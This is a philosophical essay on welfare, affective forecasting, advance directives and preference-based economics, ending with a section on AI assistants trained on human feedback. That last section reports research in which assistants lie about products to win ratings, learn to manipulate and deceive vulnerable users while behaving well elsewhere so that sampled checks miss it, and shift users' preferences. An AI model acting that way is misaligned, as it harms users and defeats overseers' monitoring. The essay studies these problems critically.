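Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, tested whether the wording of the question explains some of the error. Three weeks before the 2008 presidential election, they asked students to imagine that Barack Obama had won and to predict either how happy they would feel in general or how happy they would feel about his election. One to three days after he won, half the students in each group reported their general happiness and half their happiness about the result. The analysis covered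 the 394 students who clearly preferred one candidate. They overestimated their reaction when the later question was about their happiness in general, with no mention of the election. Their predictions were much more accurate when the later question was about Obama's victory.

Many people also seem to misread the general question. Levine and colleagues asked 163 students how happy they would be, in general, in the week after getting a worse exam grade than they expected. Of those who answered the question in its usual form, 63 per cent said afterwards that they had taken it to mean how they would feel when the grade came to mind. Among those who first answered a separate question about their feelings towards the grade, only 39 per cent did. Their average prediction was also less gloomy, at 4.94 on a nine-point scale compared with 3.48.

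Levine and colleagues then combined 84 studies covering 9,870 participants. They measured each overestimate in standard deviations, with 0.2 counting as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| Question about actual feelings | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
|---|---|---|
| How do you feel in general? | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| How do you feel about the event? | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the estimate of 0.80 differed significantly from zero. Wilson and Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that Levine and colleagues had left out studies that contradicted them, misclassified others and merged conditions that were meant to produce opposite effects. Levine, Lench and colleagues answered in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (2013) that these corrections raised the estimate of 0.37 to 0.53 and the estimate of −0.01 to 0.50 (0.35 without the most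 disputed studies). Each estimate rests on about seven studies, so a few decisions about how to classify a study make a large difference.

One of those decisions was whether a question asked a couple of minutes later counts as immediate. Levine and colleagues tested this with a newspaper story about a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted that reading the whole story would make them feel bad at a level of 4.92 out of 9. People who read the whole story and were asked straight afterwards reported 4.33, which was not significantly lower. Another group first answered two questions about matters such as how well written the story was, and reported 3.41. Another first watched a neutral two-minute video, and reported 2.93. A feeling can evidently fade a good deal within two minutes, so "how she responds to the thing" is less definite than Sumner's objection suggests.

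Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their general happiness. They disagree about how well people predict their feelings about the event itself, which are the relevant feelings in the disappointment case. Even on Wilson and Gilbert's figures, the overestimate is medium-sized. A typical person who gets what she wanted is probably less thrilled than she expected, but she doesn't find it worthless.

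### Later studies, and tastes that change

Much of this research studied students and unusual events. Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) note the focus on unusual events in *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, and instead study how people expect to feel in a day, in a week or about something coming up in their daily lives. Age may matter too. In *Divergent directions of bias* (2026), younger adults overestimated their future emotions and older adults underestimated theirs. If that holds up, results from undergraduates are a poor guide to older adults, who most often write down their wishes for medical care.

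Feelings before an event may also be stronger than feelings after it, even when the event doesn't disappoint. *Looking forward, looking back*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, covers a 2007 finding by Van Boven and Ashworth that anticipation stirs more emotion than looking back. When Chin and Feldman repeated the work in 2025, the effect appeared again for menstruation but only partly for Thanksgiving and holidays. Where the effect holds, someone who was excited about a trip in May and feels calm about it in September need not think the trip was a letdown.

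None of these studies asked directly whether people still wanted the thing when they got it, so they are better evidence about disappointment than about lapsed desires. The closest evidence concerns projection bias, which Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) defines as exaggerating how far one's future tastes will resemble one's present ones. Richards's supporters did something like this. Before the election they rated Bush 2.93 out of 7 as a potential governor, and expected to rate him the same a month later if he won. By then they rated him 3.60, although he had not yet taken office.

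An informed desire theorist can use projection bias to explain why people are often surprised when a desire lapses, but not to account for people who expected the change.

### Choice and experience as measures of welfare

In 2012, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues asked people which of two options they would choose and which they thought would make them happier. One pair was a job with reasonable hours and a better-paid job that left less time for sleep. The two answers usually agreed, but they differed in systematic ways. People sometimes said they would choose an option they expected to make them less happy. Their expectations about purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status helped explain these choices.

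These people expected to be less happy and chose the option anyway, like the man who finishes his father's boat. They had not mispredicted their feelings. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant describes a painter who is miserable because of poverty and constant rejections. He could be happier as an accountant, but he firmly judges that his life goes better if he keeps painting. A hedonist must say he is mistaken about his own welfare, while many desire theorists will say he may be right.

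A researcher who asks the painter about his mood will get a different answer from one who asks how satisfied he is with his life. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found such a difference when they surveyed Swedish lottery players between 5 and 22 years after the draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and this effect showed no sign of fading. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. Because chance decides who wins, this comparison is more reliable than one between people who did and did not get tenure. The lasting effect on life satisfaction also counts against the common belief that people quickly get used to good fortune and end up reporting that they are no better off.

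Life satisfaction surveys are popular partly because they are quick to answer. According to Plant, people can usually answer the standard question in under 30 seconds, whereas dividing the previous day into episodes and scoring each one takes about 40 minutes. He adds that the survey question lets people judge their lives by their own standards, so their answers probably contain useful information whatever welfare turns out to be. Still, he rejects the claim that welfare *consists in* life satisfaction.

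The same distinction limits what the forecasting studies can show, since they measure how people feel. Baber and a hedonist could accept every figure in the tenure study and still disagree about how much tenure benefited the professors who got it, because they disagree about whether anything besides feelings counts. The hedonist would conclude that tenure did them little good, since they were hardly happier than colleagues who were denied it. Baber would say that it did them good because they wanted it, whether or not it improved their mood.

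The studies do bear on how much satisfying a desire is worth on an *informed* desire theory. Suppose an assistant professor wants tenure with a strength of 9, but would want it with a strength of only 7 if she foresaw how little it would change her ordinary days. On an informed desire theory, getting tenure is worth 7 to her. If people routinely overestimate how much things will improve their general happiness, many of their desires are stronger than they would be with better information, and adding up actual desires overstates the benefit.

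### The contented patient

An advance directive is a document in which a competent person decides which treatments doctors may give her if she later becomes unable to decide. It exists because of the time gap between making a choice and having it carried out. Usually the directive doesn't conflict with the patient's present wishes, since an unconscious patient has none, but it can when a patient with dementia still has wishes.

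Ronald Dworkin discussed the best-known case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Margo was a real patient with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student, Andrew Firlik, used to visit. She enjoyed her days, painted the same simple picture over and over, and struck Firlik as one of the happiest people he had met. Dworkin supposes that such a patient had signed a directive years earlier, while mentally competent, refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get once she had dementia. He asks what doctors should do if she then gets pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

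Dworkin thinks the doctors should follow the directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, which are interests in enjoying things, from critical interests, which are interests in making one's life good as a whole. Margo still has experiential interests, and antibiotics would serve them. But she can no longer judge her life as a whole, so no later judgment has replaced the one she made when she signed. Dworkin argues that withholding the drugs both respects her autonomy and serves her good, because her good includes her life not ending in a way she thought would spoil it.

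Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995, in *Dworkin on Dementia*, that doctors should treat the patient in front of them. She argued that many people don't care much about giving their lives an overall shape, and take things as they come. People who sign directives often know little about what dementia is like, and nobody checks their understanding as a doctor would before an operation. They also can't reconsider once they have the illness. She also raised the possibility that the psychological links between the earlier and later patient may be too weak to give the earlier one any special authority over the later.

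Suppose Margo wanted with a strength of 9 not to be kept alive with dementia, and her present desires to paint, eat and see visitors have a combined strength of 5. On the basic formula, withholding the drugs gives 4 (9 − 5) and treating her gives −4 (5 − 9). If only present desires count, withholding gives −5 and treating gives 5. (Both calculations leave out the desires she would later have if she recovered, which would favour treatment.) Heathwood and Choo would therefore agree with Dresser that following the directive does Margo no good. On Dorsey's view, following it makes her better off in the years when she held the wish, but a doctor who considers only present and future benefits can ignore that. Of the theorists discussed so far, Baber supports Dworkin the most.

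Dworkin's point about lost capacities does distinguish Margo's case from Gary's, though. Gary stopped wanting to live in Japan while he was still able to think about it. Margo never changed her mind about the directive, so her wish ended more like Ana's wish for bail reform, which Ana never gave up. Someone who believes that the bail reform benefits Ana therefore has some reason to think that following the directive benefits Margo. But Ana is dead and loses nothing from the vote in Parliament, whereas Margo would lose a life she enjoys. Even a theorist who counts Margo's old wish has to weigh it against that loss.

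Agnieszka Jaworska questioned in 1999 whether patients like this have lost as much as Dworkin supposed. She argued that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still value things, not just want them, long after they have lost track of their lives as a whole. A patient who takes pride in helping others, and thinks she would be a worse person if she stopped, has a view about what matters. If that view now supports going on living, Dworkin can't say that no later judgment competes with her earlier one.

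### How stable the wishes are

Directives would be less troubling if people seldom changed their minds. In a 2014 systematic review, Catherine Auriemma and colleagues examined studies that asked the same people about end-of-life care more than once. Of the 24 studies with usable figures, 17 found that more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Seriously ill people were more consistent than older adults in reasonable health, and refusals of treatment were more stable than requests for it. The reviewers could not calculate an overall rate because the studies differed too much in their methods and in the time between interviews.

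This is fairly reassuring about someone who signs a refusal while already ill and loses consciousness a few months later, but less so about a healthy 60-year-old planning for dementia at 80. Even at 70 per cent stability, nearly a third of the recorded preferences had changed. Researchers can also measure stability only among people who can still answer the questions, so a study of this kind can't show what someone in Margo's condition would say about the directive.

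Forecasting studies suggest that people tend to overestimate how unhappy a bad event will leave them, and a healthy person might make this mistake about dementia. Gilbert and colleagues think people make it because they overlook their own capacity to adjust. That capacity may not survive dementia, although Margo's contentment shows that some patients do find their days pleasant. If Margo signed only because she expected to be wretched, her refusal was uninformed, and an informed desire theorist need not count it. If she knew that she might be happy and signed because she did not want her family's last years with her to be like that, better information would not change her wish.

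English law draws a similar line. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors need not follow an advance refusal if there are reasonable grounds for believing that the patient did not anticipate her current circumstances and that anticipating them would have affected her decision. The refusal is also not binding if she has done anything clearly inconsistent with its remaining her fixed decision. The Act does not specify whether this includes behaviour after she has lost capacity. If such behaviour counts, Margo's evident pleasure in her days might be enough to invalidate her refusal, and the Act would come close to Dresser's position.

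A doctor can also follow a directive for reasons other than the patient's benefit. He may think that people are entitled to control what happens to their bodies, or that patients will trust hospitals more if they know doctors will respect their instructions. Someone who accepts such reasons can agree with Choo that Margo gains nothing from the directive and still think her doctor should obey it.

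### Preferences as evidence

Governments face the time gap on a larger scale, because they often ask people what they want and deliver it years later. Traditional welfare economics does not treat this delay separately. Fanciullo's *On Sense and Preference* describes economists as assuming that people choose what they prefer and are better off when their preferences are satisfied, so that choices can be used to measure welfare.

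Fanciullo thinks both assumptions are false unless "prefer" has a special meaning. In an example he takes from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, Jill drinks water at dinner because she promised her husband to stay sober. In one sense she preferred wine, but in another, which takes her promise into account, she preferred water. Her choice reveals only the second preference, and an economist who infers from it that water was better for her has confused keeping a promise with getting a benefit. Fanciullo connects this with Heathwood's distinction between genuine attraction and a mere disposition to act. He argues that one sense of "preference" is closely connected with choice and the other with welfare.

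Hausman and Michael McPherson argued in 2009 that economists can treat people's preferences as evidence of what is good for them, without assuming that welfare consists in satisfying those preferences. The evidence is good when people are choosing with their own benefit in mind and know enough to judge it well, but bad when they have false beliefs about the options or are choosing for someone else's sake, like a parent who takes on a risk to spare a child. Economists who take this view can keep using data about choices without deciding between hedonism, desire theories and objective list theories.

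The view also gives a simple explanation of why delay matters. Gary's wish at 21 to live in Japan was good evidence that living there would suit him at 22. By the time he is 30 and has lost interest, that wish is very poor evidence of what would suit him, and his present indifference is much better evidence. An official who uses preferences only as evidence therefore has no reason to rely on a form Gary filled in nine years ago when he can ask Gary again.

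It is harder to know what to do when people's present preferences also seem mistaken. Fanciullo discusses the proposal that economists should aim to satisfy *latent* preferences, the ones people would act on if they were perfectly rational. He cites Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend policies that steer people towards better choices without forbidding the alternatives. For example, an employer might enrol all new staff in a pension scheme and let them opt out. Thaler and Sunstein say such policies should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

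One objection is that nobody can observe the preferences of a perfectly rational person, so officials may attribute their own to her. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made a related argument in 2016, that behavioural economists assume a rational agent with consistent preferences lies beneath people's errors, and that psychology gives no reason to believe in one. Fanciullo thinks a deeper problem, familiar from the full-information theories, is that a person's rational counterpart might have interests so different from hers that satisfying its preferences would leave her indifferent or even upset. A perfectly rational parent may also still accept harm to protect a child, so removing irrationality doesn't leave only preferences about one's own good.

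Delay also makes the phrase "as judged by themselves" ambiguous. A 25-year-old who would rather spend her money now may be grateful at 70 that her employer enrolled her in a pension plan, or she may wish she had travelled while she was fitter. Either judgment could be rational. An official who appeals to her latent preferences has to decide which age to ask about. Sobel raised the same difficulty for ideal advisers.

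Sugden proposes instead that governments give people opportunities without trying to work out what they would want. On his view, a person has an interest in being able to get whatever she turns out to want, even if her wants change and she can't explain why. This approach handles the time gap well when choices are reversible. An employee who can change her pension contributions every year doesn't depend on a forecast she made at 25, and a patient who is still competent can revoke her advance directive.

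But it gives little guidance when someone has to commit in advance. Suppose a town votes for a bypass that takes twelve years to build. By the time it opens, some of the voters have died, others have moved away, and many of those who remain have come to prefer the quiet fields it replaced. A second vote after six years would have been better evidence of what residents would want when the road opened, but by then half the money had been spent and the fields were already covered in gravel.

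## AI systems that act on preferences stated in advance

The planners of a bypass ask people what they want and deliver it years later. Developers of AI assistants leave a similar but usually shorter time gap. They ask people which answers they prefer, then train a system on the replies before anyone knows how well the advice in those answers works. Users create another gap when they give an assistant a standing instruction, which it may still be following after they have changed their minds.

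### From a comparison to a training target

Developers call the common method reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a model that can already write text. The model produces two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. After collecting thousands of these comparisons, the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will pick. The reward model gives each answer a score, and a simple formula turns the scores into a prediction:

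probability of picking A = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73 per cent of the time. If people keep picking B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. Finally, the developers train the first model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now also use other training material, such as examples based on a written statement of how the model should behave, but that human feedback still plays a central role.

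Suppose someone asks a model which of three televisions to buy. Whether the answer helps depends on the television that arrives, but the evaluator has only read the answer, so she has to guess. The model can earn a higher score by giving better advice or by making her expect more from the same advice.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes such judgments as retrospective because people make them after the system has answered. They are retrospective about the answer, but people still make them before the outcome of following it.

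### Judging advice before and after the outcome

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed showing evaluators an outcome before they judge an assistant's answer. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones could be unethical, so a model simulates what the user does next and what she gets. The simulation may be wrong, but its predictions about a product don't depend on the assistant's answer, so the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

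Liang and colleagues trained two small open models as shopping assistants. The assistant could see the prices and features of three products, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model played the customers and evaluators. They scored each customer's result as 0 if she bought nothing and −1 if she bought a product without the feature she needed. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price she paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8.

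As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction ratings rose while the customers' results fell below zero. In one example, the assistant trained this way falsely told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two of the products had it. The assistant trained with simulated outcomes correctly said that none of the three did.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people for a study with ten shopping scenarios. Participants received a requirement, questioned one of the two assistants, decided whether to buy and rated the service out of 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Participants rated the service again, and buyers could return what they had bought. The researchers counted each return as regret.

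| | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average result for the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row alone would have given a developer no reason to prefer the second assistant. The study also measures how satisfied people felt separately from whether they got what they needed. For the first assistant, the early ratings did not correlate significantly with the customers' results.

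A customer who needs 8K resolution and gets a television without it has not got what she wanted, so this is not a case of Dead Sea apples, and Baber and Sumner can agree that the purchase did her no good in that respect. The researchers also assigned the requirements and kept them the same throughout, so no desire lapsed. The results are good evidence that hindsight can correct false expectations, at least in simple purchases, but they don't show whether a person's earlier or later judgment should count when she has changed.

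A developer who simulates outcomes must also decide how far ahead to look. A person may be delighted with a job after a week, bored after a year and grateful for it after ten. The developer couldn't determine which of these reactions to train on by making the simulation more accurate.

### Ratings, engagement and regret

Social media companies often rank posts without asking users what they want, by predicting which posts a user will share, answer or linger over and treating this engagement as a sign of her preferences. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this assumption with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets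 and asked the user whether she wanted to see more tweets like each one.

Users rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. These findings fit Heathwood's distinction between being attracted to something and merely being disposed to pursue it, since a person can spend ten minutes on an argument she would rather not have seen.

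Milli and colleagues asked for these ratings while people were looking at the tweets, so they did not measure later regret. If we treat the list of accounts a user follows as a standing instruction, which is an inference from the study's design, then carrying out that earlier instruction served users better for politics but slightly worse overall.

Sharma and colleagues come closer to measuring regret. They used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked at the time. They looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or value judgments, or lead her to act against her own values, for instance by sending a partner messages Claude had written in full. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, which involved false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

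In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than average. The share was well below average for interactions with signs that users had actually acted against their values. This doesn't show that people liked the advice and later regretted it, because the two groups were not the same conversations rated twice. The signs of having acted often included expressions of regret, which helps explain the low ratings. Sharma and colleagues could detect regret only if the user expressed it in the same conversation.

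They did find about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and many of these people regretted it almost at once. A typical comment was "It wasn't me." But most users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it went on believing it, and these interactions received more positive ratings than average. Asking such users for feedback after the outcome wouldn't correct the mistake, because they would still hold the false belief.

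Sharma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model would favour distorting responses. They wrote 360 artificial prompts likely to elicit such responses, sampled 32 responses to each, and used an ordinary reward model to select the highest-scoring ones. This neither raised nor lowered the proportion of distorting responses by much.

### Systems that change the preferences they serve

A system can also earn better ratings by changing what its user wants. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), Carroll and others showed in 2022 that recommender systems can have an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues extended this analysis to AI systems in general.

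Developers usually assume that one fixed reward function assigns a value to everything a system does. Carroll and colleagues let this function change with a person's state of mind, which the system can influence. The same action may then have different values under the person's old and new preferences, and the developer has to choose which preferences to use.

In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, which gives the first showing a value of −100. But it would turn him into a believer who values each later showing at 100. If leaving him alone counts as 0, and the developer values each step by what Bob wants at that step, then the value of showing him conspiracy theories for *n* steps is:

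−100 + 100 × (n − 1)

This comes to 0 after two steps and 800 after ten, so a system that plans more than two steps ahead will do best by converting him.

Using only Bob's original preferences avoids this result if he starts as a sceptic. But if he starts as a believer, the system will try to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues also adapt Parfit's example of the young poet. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant could persuade him to, but he would then dislike being a poet, valuing it at −10 at every step. The assistant should still persuade him and then keep him writing, judged by his original preferences.

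If only a person's final preferences count, the system has even more freedom, because it can ignore what she wanted earlier. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction might soothe her worries instead of improving her diet, because that is easier. She would end up content with eating fast food, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

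Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, including these three. The most cautious allows a system to act only in ways that are at least as good as doing nothing according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. For Bob, this rules out everything except leaving him alone. They conclude that each of the eight either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They remain hopeful, because people manage without a theory to help friends whose preferences change.

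Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive people to get good ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations could easily miss the manipulation.

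*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in a person's moral preferences, which an AI system should respect, from illegitimate ones, and argues that developers need to know what caused a change. A person's later judgments should count if she has thought more carefully about the relevant information, but perhaps not if she has stopped paying attention to it.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting how much a system may change a person's preferences. Developers would estimate how her preferences would change under some baseline and measure how far the system moves them from it. One limit would apply to the total change over a period and another to any single step. This would restrain the system that aims to convert Bob, but limits on size and speed don't distinguish good influence from bad. The neighbour who took Ana to the choir gave her a new enthusiasm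 within an hour, and a strict speed limit would have ruled that out.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* extends the question from individuals to whole populations. It also reports that Kanwal and Tran argued in 2026 for treating alignment, or making AI systems act according to human values, as a matter of regulating how these systems influence the way human preferences develop.

### Whether preferences are the right target

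Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an assistant should not aim simply to satisfy its user's preferences. They call the approach they reject "preferentist", a term they take from Baber but apply to a group of assumptions about choice and rationality as well as welfare.

Tan and colleagues argue that preferences aren't basic, because people form them from their values and their reasons. Suppose a woman prefers the train to the plane because she cares about the climate and is in no hurry. If her father falls ill, an assistant can't work out what to book from a record that she preferred the train, but it might be able to from her reasons. For similar reasons, Tan and colleagues doubt that a reward model trained in one context will be a good guide in others.

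Their argument about time resembles the conclusion about Ana's informed desires. An assistant can try to satisfy the preferences a person would have if she were better informed, and this works when she changes her mind because she has learned something. But preferences also drift, adapt to what is available, or change because the person decides to change them. In those cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. If the system satisfies whatever she currently wants, it has a reason to influence her. Adding up what she wants at different times requires a weight for each time and treats her as a series of moments instead of one person.

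Tan and colleagues also observe that people who compare answers for a developer are usually judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not reporting what they want for themselves. So developers are already training systems to meet a standard, and preferences are only evidence of what meets it. For a general assistant, they suggest the standard of a good assistant. Such an assistant would admit that it is uncertain about a person's wishes and not pretend to know which of two very different options is better for her. It would help her make an informed choice, let her values develop without manipulating them, and refuse to harm others on her behalf.

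This seems right about what the comparisons measure, and it explains why an assistant shouldn't do everything that might increase its user's welfare. But it doesn't solve the problem of changing preferences. A good assistant supports acceptable changes and avoids manipulation, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones. Their standard also doesn't directly settle whether Alice's assistant should order the burger.

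### Four rules for an old instruction

Suppose Gary, at 21, told an AI assistant to accept any posting to Japan for him. The company offers him one when he is 30. The assistant could carry out the instruction, carry it out only if Gary still wants to go, act on its prediction of how he would react to living there, or ask him again. The table applies these rules to the original case and two variations.

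| Gary at 30 | Carry it out | Only if the wish persists | Act on the predicted reaction | Ask again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't want to go, and would be just as content at home | Accept | Decline | No reason to accept | He has no reason to say yes |
| Doesn't want to go, but would love it | Accept | Decline | Accept | He probably says no |
| Wants to go, but would find it empty | Accept | Accept | Decline | He probably says yes |

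Neither Carroll and colleagues nor Tan and colleagues compare these rules, so linking the rules to theories of welfare requires inference. Baber's theory most supports carrying out the instruction, if Gary's wish was informed and didn't depend on his continuing to have it. Even her theory could favor declining if going would frustrate stronger wishes he has now. Dorsey's view gives this rule little support, because it implies that accepting would benefit Gary only at 21. The corresponding objective in Carroll and colleagues' comparison uses only original preferences and would push Derek into poetry.

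Concurrentists and Choo both support the rule that the wish must persist. But the rule needs a safeguard that their theories don't include, because if Gary's going were convenient for the assistant, it could revive his enthusiasm and then truthfully report that he wants to go.

A hedonist would act on the predicted reaction. Sumner's theory supports something similar, but it also requires Gary's happiness to be informed and autonomous. This requirement is an advantage here because Alice's contentment with fast food would not count in full if the assistant had manipulated her into it. Predicting reactions is difficult in practice because people make systematic errors about their own future feelings, and an assistant trained on their early ratings may reproduce those errors.

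Most theories of welfare can recommend asking again because it is a way of getting evidence, though no particular theory implies it. An informed desire theorist would have the assistant describe the posting accurately before asking. The assistant must also word the question carefully, since asking about "your dream of living in Japan" is already a form of persuasion.

If asking were only a way of getting evidence, an assistant that predicted well would rarely need to ask. Suppose it knows that Gary would refuse, but calculates a 90 per cent chance that he would love Japan and gain 7, and a 10 per cent chance that he would hate it and lose 5. The expected gain is 5.8 (0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 5). If welfare depends on his later reaction and nothing else matters, the assistant should accept without asking, since he would say no if asked. A desire theorist can reply that Gary also wants to make such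 decisions himself. But if that desire has a strength of only 2, accepting is still better for him in expectation.

Respect for Gary's choice better explains why the assistant should ask. You should ask before borrowing a friend's car even if you are sure she would agree, and if she refuses, you should not take it, even if lending it would have done her good. Tan and colleagues' good assistant respects a person's autonomy in this way, helping him choose without trying to optimise his life.

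Respect for choice is harder to apply to Alice, because she has made two choices. She expected to ask for fast food and told the assistant to refuse. If it asks her again, her first instruction achieves nothing, but if it always refuses, she can't change her mind. One solution would be to let her decide in advance how she can cancel the instruction, for example by confirming a day later. A craving would usually pass by then, but a considered change of mind would not.

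Sometimes the assistant can't ask what someone wants now. If Gary is on a long flight and the company wants an answer that evening, an instruction he gave nine years ago is poor evidence of what he wants, and the assistant should prefer whichever answer he can most easily reverse. If Ana told an assistant to send her research on bail to Parliament after her death, there is no later wish to discover. Her choice, which she never withdrew, gives the assistant a reason to send the research, whether or not bail reform can still benefit her.
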